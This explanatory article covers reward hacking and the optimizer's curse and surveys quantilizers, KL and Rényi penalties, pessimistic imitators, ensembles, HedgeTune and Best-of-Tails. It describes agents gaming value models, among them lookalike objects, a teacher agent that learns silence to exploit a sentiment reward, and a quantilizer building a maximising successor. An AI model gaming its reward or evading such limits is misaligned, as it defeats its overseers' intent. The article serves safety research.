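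Foster compared planning to drawing images from a program that generates realistic faces. If someone generated 10,000 images and kept the five that a face classifier scored highest, Foster would bet that all five were still faces. The classifier gives absurdly high scores to some images that look nothing like a face, but the program would hardly ever produce such an image. DaemonicSigil accepted the prediction but replied that choosing the best of 10,000 is limited selection, and that a far larger sample could still turn up the rare misleading images. By this point, they disagreed about the base distribution of plans and how strongly the agent selects from it.

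### What would separate the two sides

All of them accept that choosing the plan with the highest estimated value out of every possible plan makes the optimizer's curse as strong as it can be. Foster said that an agent which weighed every possible future by its estimated value would need a value model that withstands adversarial search, but expected competent agents to avoid such planning because it is wasteful and predictably goes wrong. DaemonicSigil could not think of a practical design for a powerful reinforcement learning agent that wouldn't search for errors in its value model, and expected better planning to find more of them.

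Turner and Baker warn against designing an agent that wants only high ratings, and their warning would hold even if nobody ever built one. Turner's alternative is to take a pretrained model and reward it whenever it collects diamonds, in the hope that it comes to value diamonds, so its success depends on what training produces. Shah's almost-value-child and DaemonicSigil's liemonds are two ways this could fail. Neither the warning nor the story of the two children shows how likely such failures are. Turner later reread the work and still considered it a "medium-sized insight" that applies to people sometimes and perhaps eventually to agents built on language models.

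An experiment could test the rival predictions. Foster mentions CoinRun, a video game in which an agent might learn either to reach a coin or to reach the right-hand side of the level. Moving the coin shows which it has learned. Researchers could similarly train agents to collect an object in an environment without lookalikes, then move them to one where they could work out how to make lookalikes easily. If Foster is right, the agents will mostly keep making the real object, even with much more time to plan. If DaemonicSigil is right, they will switch to making lookalikes as their planning improves.

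The same environment could include a way to raise the rating without producing either object. If Turner is right, agents that can foresee this result will reject that option. If an agent rejected it but still filled its warehouse with lookalikes, that would support Turner's view of errors by the agent's own standard and Byrnes's view of errors by the designer's standard.

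## Ways of limiting selection to where the estimate is reliable

Developers who can limit how strongly an agent selects don't have to predict whether it will find the errors in its own values. Every such method gives up some good options to avoid badly overrated ones and assumes something about options that few people have examined.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take in its place, rather than always taking the option with the highest estimate. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

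The guarantee covers any harm that the estimate leaves out. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the base distribution's expected harm. Suppose one in a million of the trading plans people come up with would crash the stock market, and the agent's estimate counts only its own profit. With q = 0.01, the agent picks one of these plans at most once in 10,000 choices, even if they have the highest estimates, in which case a maximiser would pick one every time.

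The developer needs to know that harmful plans are rare, but not which plans are harmful. *Explained simply quantilizers* calls the chance of an extreme action minuscule, but this is true only if the base distribution produces extreme actions with probability much lower than q. If one plan in 50 would crash the market, an agent that samples from the top 1% of plans (q = 0.01) might choose such a plan every time.

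As *When to use quantilization* explains, Taylor also proved that no other agent can achieve a higher estimated value under the same limit on how much more likely an option can become. The developer therefore only has to choose q. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and true value is the score minus a hidden harm that averages k across the base distribution. The average true value is then guaranteed to be at least the average score in the top fraction q minus k/q.

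| q | Average score | Guarantee if k = 0.001 | Guarantee if k = 0.01 | Guarantee if k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.74 | 1.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 2.57 | 1.67 | −7.33 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 2.37 | −6.63 | −96.63 |

These are worst cases, in which the whole cost falls on the top-scored options. If cost were unrelated to the score, the agent would lose only k and a smaller q would always be better.

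Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster takes ten particular steps in a row, and people take each step one time in 100, so they would complete the sequence with probability 10⁻²⁰. An agent that applies q = 0.01 separately to each step could complete it every time. An agent that applies the same q once to whole plans would complete it with probability at most 10⁻¹⁸. This second agent can still choose its steps one at a time, as long as it picks each step as often as that step comes next in the selected plans that begin with the steps already taken.

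Taylor also found problems where ordinary actions already tend to have very high or very low value. If the base distribution's expected cost is large, a limit of 100 times that cost offers little protection.

### Setting q from a measured error

Turner and Baker asked what base distribution and threshold a quantilizer should use, and whether any threshold would mostly select plans that make many real diamonds. For the base distribution, a developer can use a model of human behaviour, or at least policies whose results people can evaluate. The developer can find out whether such a threshold exists by measuring how accurate the value model is.

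One way to limit selection is to let the agent make no policy more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. This limits the average loss of a value model that gives each policy a probability density over possible true values instead of a single score. The developer tests the model on policies from the base distribution. The loss on each test is the negative logarithm of the density the model gave to the correct value, plus a constant that keeps the loss from being negative, so a model that is confidently wrong has a large loss. If the average loss across the base distribution is at most L, the average loss on the agent's picks is at most L/q.

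The agent considers every value function that satisfies this limit, including those that make its favourite policies worthless. It chooses the distribution of policies with the highest average value in the worst case. In a toy calculation with 40 policies, the resulting q fell from 0.63 to 0.02 as the information about true value improved. The best distribution is often a quantilizer, but it can leave out the highest-scored policies if their estimates are too uncertain. If the developer instead limits the average distance between estimated and true value, the best distribution is always a quantilizer.

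A suitable threshold for making diamonds therefore exists if the value model is accurate enough. That accuracy would be very hard to reach if all possible plans were equally likely under the base distribution. If only one plan in a trillion were useful, q would have to be about 10⁻¹², and the average error would have to be smaller still.

Measuring accuracy this way doesn't help with situations that the tests never included. Even a familiar policy can lead to such a situation if the world has changed, and the tests can't cover outcomes that people are unable to evaluate. The limit on average loss can also be much looser than necessary. For a network that reads handwritten digits, one theoretical limit on the error rate is about 16%, while the network's actual error rate is about 1.8%. An agent that respects such a loose limit will be less capable than it could be, which gives its developers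 a reason to bypass the limit.

A quantilizer might also build a successor that maximises. MIRI replies that this will seldom happen if actions that hand decisions to a maximiser are rare in the base distribution. This protection weakens as more people delegate work to powerful AI agents, because a base distribution modelled on human behaviour will then include such delegation. The developer could penalise plans that gain much more power than the quantilizer should have, but the penalty is also an estimate and can be wrong.

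### KL penalties

Developers of language models usually limit selection by penalizing KL divergence from the base model, with strength β. This penalty limits only the average logarithm of how much more likely options become, whereas a quantilizer limits the increase for each option. Kwa and colleagues prove four theorems about this difference.

1. If scores in the base distribution are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target score and any positive limit on KL divergence, some distribution exceeds the target while staying within the limit.
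2. If scores are light-tailed, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average score, which returns to the base average as the divergence goes to zero.
3. The first result also holds for the policies of a language model, because each new token simply extends the text and the score depends only on the finished text.
4. If true value and error are independent and both light-tailed, true value has no upper limit and scores are continuous, the best policy's average true value grows without limit as β goes to zero.

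The formal statement of the fourth theorem leaves out independence, but Kwa and colleagues say in their discussion that it is required.

To see how the penalty fails, suppose an error exceeds t with probability t⁻² for any t above 1. If the chance of some set of options rises from p to r, and everything else keeps its relative probability, the KL divergence is

r log(r/p) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − p))

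Errors above 10,000 have a base probability of 10⁻⁸ and average 20,000. Raising their probability to 10⁻³ increases the average score by about 20 and produces a KL divergence of about 0.0105 nats from the base distribution.

| Size of error | Base probability | New probability | Added to average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³ | 20 | 0.0105 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 0.00015 |
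| Above 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻³ | 2,000 | 0.0197 |

If the estimate's error is independent of true value, favoring overrated answers raises estimated value without raising true value. Suppose these answers are harmful and have a probability of one in 100 million under the base distribution. A policy with a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats from that distribution can make them 100,000 times as common. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, more than 400 times as much, but can raise their probability to at most one in a million.

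With light tails, a small divergence can't buy much. For any positive number s and any distribution P that the agent might choose,

average score under P ≤ (KL divergence + log of the base average of e^(sU)) / s

If the scores have a heavy tail, the average of e^(sU) under the base distribution is infinite for every positive s, so the inequality doesn't limit the average score. For normal scores with standard deviation 1, the best choice of s limits the increase in the average score to √(2 × KL), so a divergence of 0.0105 nats can raise it by at most about 0.14. If the error is also independent of the true value, part of that increase is true value, and loosening the penalty adds more true value.

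The theorems prove that bad policies with low divergence exist, but not that training will find them. If β is fixed, Kwa and colleagues expect both score and divergence to grow large in practice, which may allow true value to rise too. They are more pessimistic about holding divergence at a fixed target, because a model that already exploits huge errors can raise its score further by making those errors larger and its ordinary answers worse.

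Limiting the score to a fixed range removes the heavy tail but can introduce a new error. If a trading agent's rewards stop at some maximum gain or loss, it has no more reason to avoid bankruptcy than to avoid a bad day that reaches the loss limit.

### Stricter penalties and best-of-N

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily. The order-2 form is the logarithm of the average of P/Q over the options the agent chooses, where P is an option's new probability and Q is its base probability. The first row of the table then has a divergence of 4.6 nats, instead of 0.0105 under KL.

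Their guarantees assume that, for some positive K and θ, the probability that a score exceeds t in absolute value is at most 2e^(−(t/K)^θ). Setting θ to 2 covers the normal distribution, 1 covers exponential tails, and values below 1 allow heavy tails. Under this condition, a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the average score. For best-of-N, the average score rises at most roughly in proportion to (log N)^(1/θ) for large N. If θ is 0.5, going from 100 options to 10,000 roughly quadruples the limit on the average score.

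Like a quantilizer, best-of-N limits how much more likely any option can become, in this case to N times its original probability. This prevents the most severe failure, in which the average score grows without limit while the distribution of options barely diverges from the original.

The condition excludes power laws such as t⁻², under which the largest of N errors averages about √(πN), or 177 for 10,000 options. The bounds also limit only the rise in estimated value, so even when they hold, heavy-tailed errors can cause the true value of the chosen option to fall back to the average.

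Zhang and colleagues tested the penalties by training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They made the reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. With a KL penalty, these scores generally kept rising as the model moved away from its starting point, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With higher-order Rényi penalties, the two scores moved together more consistently. This transformation doesn't change the order of the scores, so it would have no effect on best-of-N or a quantilizer, which use only the ranking.

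### When the base policy is an imitation

A penalty for moving away from the base policy helps only if staying close to that policy is safe. Developers rarely have the exact policy of people they trust. They have a model trained to imitate people, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can stay close to this model while behaving very differently from the people it imitates.

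Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator takes it 0.5% of the time because its data can't rule it out. If the agent behaves exactly like the imitator, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the people is infinite, even though the people's divergence from the imitator is only about 0.005 nats. An agent looking for high scores has a reason to seek out such actions.

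Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives simpler ones more weight. For each hypothesis, there is a second that makes the same predictions until some new kind of event occurs, then predicts that people will maximise the agent's score. Both fit all past data equally well. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the imitator gives the second hypothesis about a millionth of the weight of the first, and the agent can switch to maximising its score for a single penalty of about 14 nats. The penalty doesn't grow with how long the agent then behaves this way. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

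Real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral, a publicly available language model, served as the agent's base policy and also generated the student's lines. The agent received a reward when another model classified the student's replies as positive in tone.

With a limit of 20 nats of divergence for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only some of the time. In both cases, most of the divergence came early, because Mixtral tends to stay silent once a pattern of silence has started. Making conversations longer under the same total limit did not make empty replies less frequent.

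A language model that compared the transcripts preferred Mixtral's own teacher to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time. Ten nats corresponds to a frequency of one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that the teacher keeps responding with silence in even that many real conversations. The experiment supports their claim that an agent can turn an imitator towards simple behaviour that people would not show, using only a small KL divergence. The theorem also relies on policies with nearly the highest possible score usually being simple, which the experiment does not test.

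One proposed alternative is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps the hypotheses with enough weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives it 0, and an agent with finite divergence from the imitator can never take it. When the hypotheses disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help.

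If the hypotheses this imitator keeps include the correct one, an agent that stays within a KL limit of the imitator also stays within that limit of the people being imitated. Requests for help become rare over time, but the agent sometimes can't act alone and may never reach the best superhuman performance. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently.

### Choosing by a lower estimate

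An agent can apply the same pessimism to its value estimates. With s again the value model's root-mean-square error, and R the average of P/Q over the options the agent chooses, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

average true value ≥ average score − s√R

If the agent concentrates on options that are rare in the base distribution, R grows and the guaranteed value falls. Huang and colleagues penalise this ratio when a language model chooses among its answers. The ideal solution weights each answer by its base probability times the amount by which its score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0, an answer that scores 10 gets ten times the weight of an equally common answer that scores 1. A KL penalty with β = 1 would give it about 8,100 times the weight.

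Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, approximates this by drawing answers and randomly rejecting some of them. Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right penalty, it comes as close to a good alternative policy as any method can, apart from constant factors. Beyond a certain point, drawing more answers neither improves nor worsens the result. Best-of-N matches this guarantee only if N is chosen carefully and every answer the alternative policy might give is reasonably common in the base distribution. In their tests on school mathematics problems with one reward model, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as more answers were drawn, while the new algorithm's accuracy levelled off.

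To set the penalty, a developer needs to know the average squared error and how well the base distribution covers good answers. That coverage is hard to measure before anyone has found those answers. An error too rare to appear in the measurements will make s too small and the guarantee wrong.

A simpler way to get a lower estimate is to train several value models (an ensemble) and use the lowest of their scores. Suppose each of five models overrates 10% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, all five will overrate only one bad answer in 100,000, so a search through 1,000 bad answers would have about a 1% chance of finding one. If the models all learned from raters who miss the same kind of fault, they may all overrate the same 10%. The same search would then find about 100 such answers, and the lowest score would be no better than a single model's.

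Ensemble members share errors when they learn from the same flawed labels, are all missing the same kind of example, or can't represent the same distinction. Different random starting points don't prevent these shared errors. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble might help approximate their pessimistic imitator. But where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that its members cover all the relevant hypotheses.

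### Stopping before true value falls

A developer who can measure true value for some answers can look for the amount of selection that works best. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point beyond which more selection lowers true value. The paper states a theorem that as N grows, the average true value from best-of-N either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once.

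The theorem fails for some bounded true values, though it is stated for all of them. Suppose answers are worth 1 if their scores are in the top 10% but not the top 1%, or in the top 0.01%, and 0 otherwise. The highest-scoring answer then has an average true value of 0.09 with one draw, 0.70 with 20, 0.10 with 1,000 and almost 1 with 100,000. The theorem holds if the average true value of answers changes direction at most once as their score rises.

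Their method, HedgeTune, starts with a sample of answers that have both an estimated and a true value. It replaces each estimated value with its percentile u, from 0 to 1, and solves

∫ V(u) · (1 + N log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

where V(u) is the average true value at that percentile and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The left-hand side is the rate at which average true value changes with N. For example, if V(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰, true value rises until about the 95th percentile and then drops to zero at the top. The solution is N = 10, with an average true value of 0.82. A single draw and the best of 100 both give 0.49. Since the equation also holds at a low point, the developer has to check that the solution is a peak.

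HedgeTune can also tune two gentler methods. Soft best-of-N draws N answers and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λU), so it chooses at random when λ = 0 and approaches ordinary best-of-N as λ grows. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers and picks the highest-scoring one. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score, so a developer can use it to imitate training with different KL penalties without retraining the model.

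Khalaf and colleagues tested these methods on 60,000 answers to one prompt, after altering the estimated scores to be wrong only near the top. When the top 5% were wrong, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true value than ordinary best-of-N from about 50 draws onwards. They also trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Wherever true value rose and then fell as selection increased, tuning found a setting near the peak. When using a reward model reduced true value at every level of selection, the best setting ignored the model's scores.

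HedgeTune needs true values from the region where selection goes wrong, as does the cap on N that Gui and colleagues set by marking answers. People or a stronger model must provide these values, which costs money. A fault that occurs in one answer in a million will probably not appear in a sample of 60,000.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust selection for each prompt without marking its answers. They scale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and measure how crowded the answers are near the maximum. They use a version of the Hill estimator, which for the K highest scores is

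κ = (1/K) · Σ log[(1 − U_(K+1)) / (1 − U_i)]

In Hsu and colleagues' model, 1% of answers score above 0.9 if the parameter κ is 0.5, and about 32% do if κ is 2. They call the second case heavy-tailed, although a score with a maximum has no heavy tail in the usual sense. They argue that the agent should select strongly when high scores are rare, in order to find them, and more cautiously when high scores are common, because selection then gains little and may favour errors.

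The method turns κ into a setting a = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a typical value across prompts. It then picks each answer with a probability proportional to

[1 + (a − 1)U/λ]^(1/(a−1))

When a is close to 1, this is soft best-of-N with selection strength 1/λ. When a is 2, the weight rises only linearly with the score, as it does under pessimistic selection. If λ is 0.1, an answer that scores 1 has 148 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 when a is close to 1, 2.9 times when a is 1.5, and 1.8 times when a is 2.

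Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on two sets of mathematics problems and a set of mathematics and chemistry questions, with three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 answers per question. Best-of-N tended to lose accuracy as the number of answers grew, while the pessimistic rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than the pessimistic rule and avoided Best-of-N's later decline. It showed the same pattern on general requests, where a reward model judged the answers.

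However, κ describes only the scores. Many answers near the maximum could mean that the question is easy or that the reward model is easy to fool, and κ would be the same in both cases. The spread of the highest scores was a poor guide in Gui and colleagues' tests. Their result is a reason to test Best-of-Tails on marked answers first, though it doesn't refute the method, because they used a different measure and rule. The estimate of κ is also noisy with fewer than 50 answers.

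### What each method must know

| Method | What the developer must know about the region to avoid | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | The base distribution rarely goes there, or its expected cost there is small | Misses rare good options |
| q from measured error | The same, plus a reliable limit on average error | Needs a very accurate value model for strong selection |
| KL penalty | Errors there are light-tailed and independent of true value | Limits improvement, and can fail at almost no divergence |
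| Pessimistic imitator | One of its hypotheses correctly describes how people would act there | Requests for help, and no efficient way to compute it |
| Pessimistic selection | Average squared error, and how well the base distribution covers good options | Can stop improving early |
| Ensemble | At least one member gives a low score to each bad option | Training and running several models |
| HedgeTune | True values for a sample of options there | Marking answers |
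| Best-of-Tails | Crowded high scores are a sign of danger | Settings that need testing, and noisy estimates from few answers |

The quantilizer needs the least information about the region of extreme options, because it uses no true values from there and assumes nothing about the shape of the errors. HedgeTune needs the most direct information but gives up the least performance where that information is good. A developer can combine them by choosing N with HedgeTune and capping N at a fixed limit in case the sample missed a rare fault.

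Limiting how much more likely an option can become restricts good options as well as bad ones. If a language model writes a correct proof of a theorem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer based on it with q = 0.01 will produce one at most once in 10,000 attempts. Three million attempts by the model would include a correct proof about 95% of the time, but finding it requires something as reliable as a proof checker.
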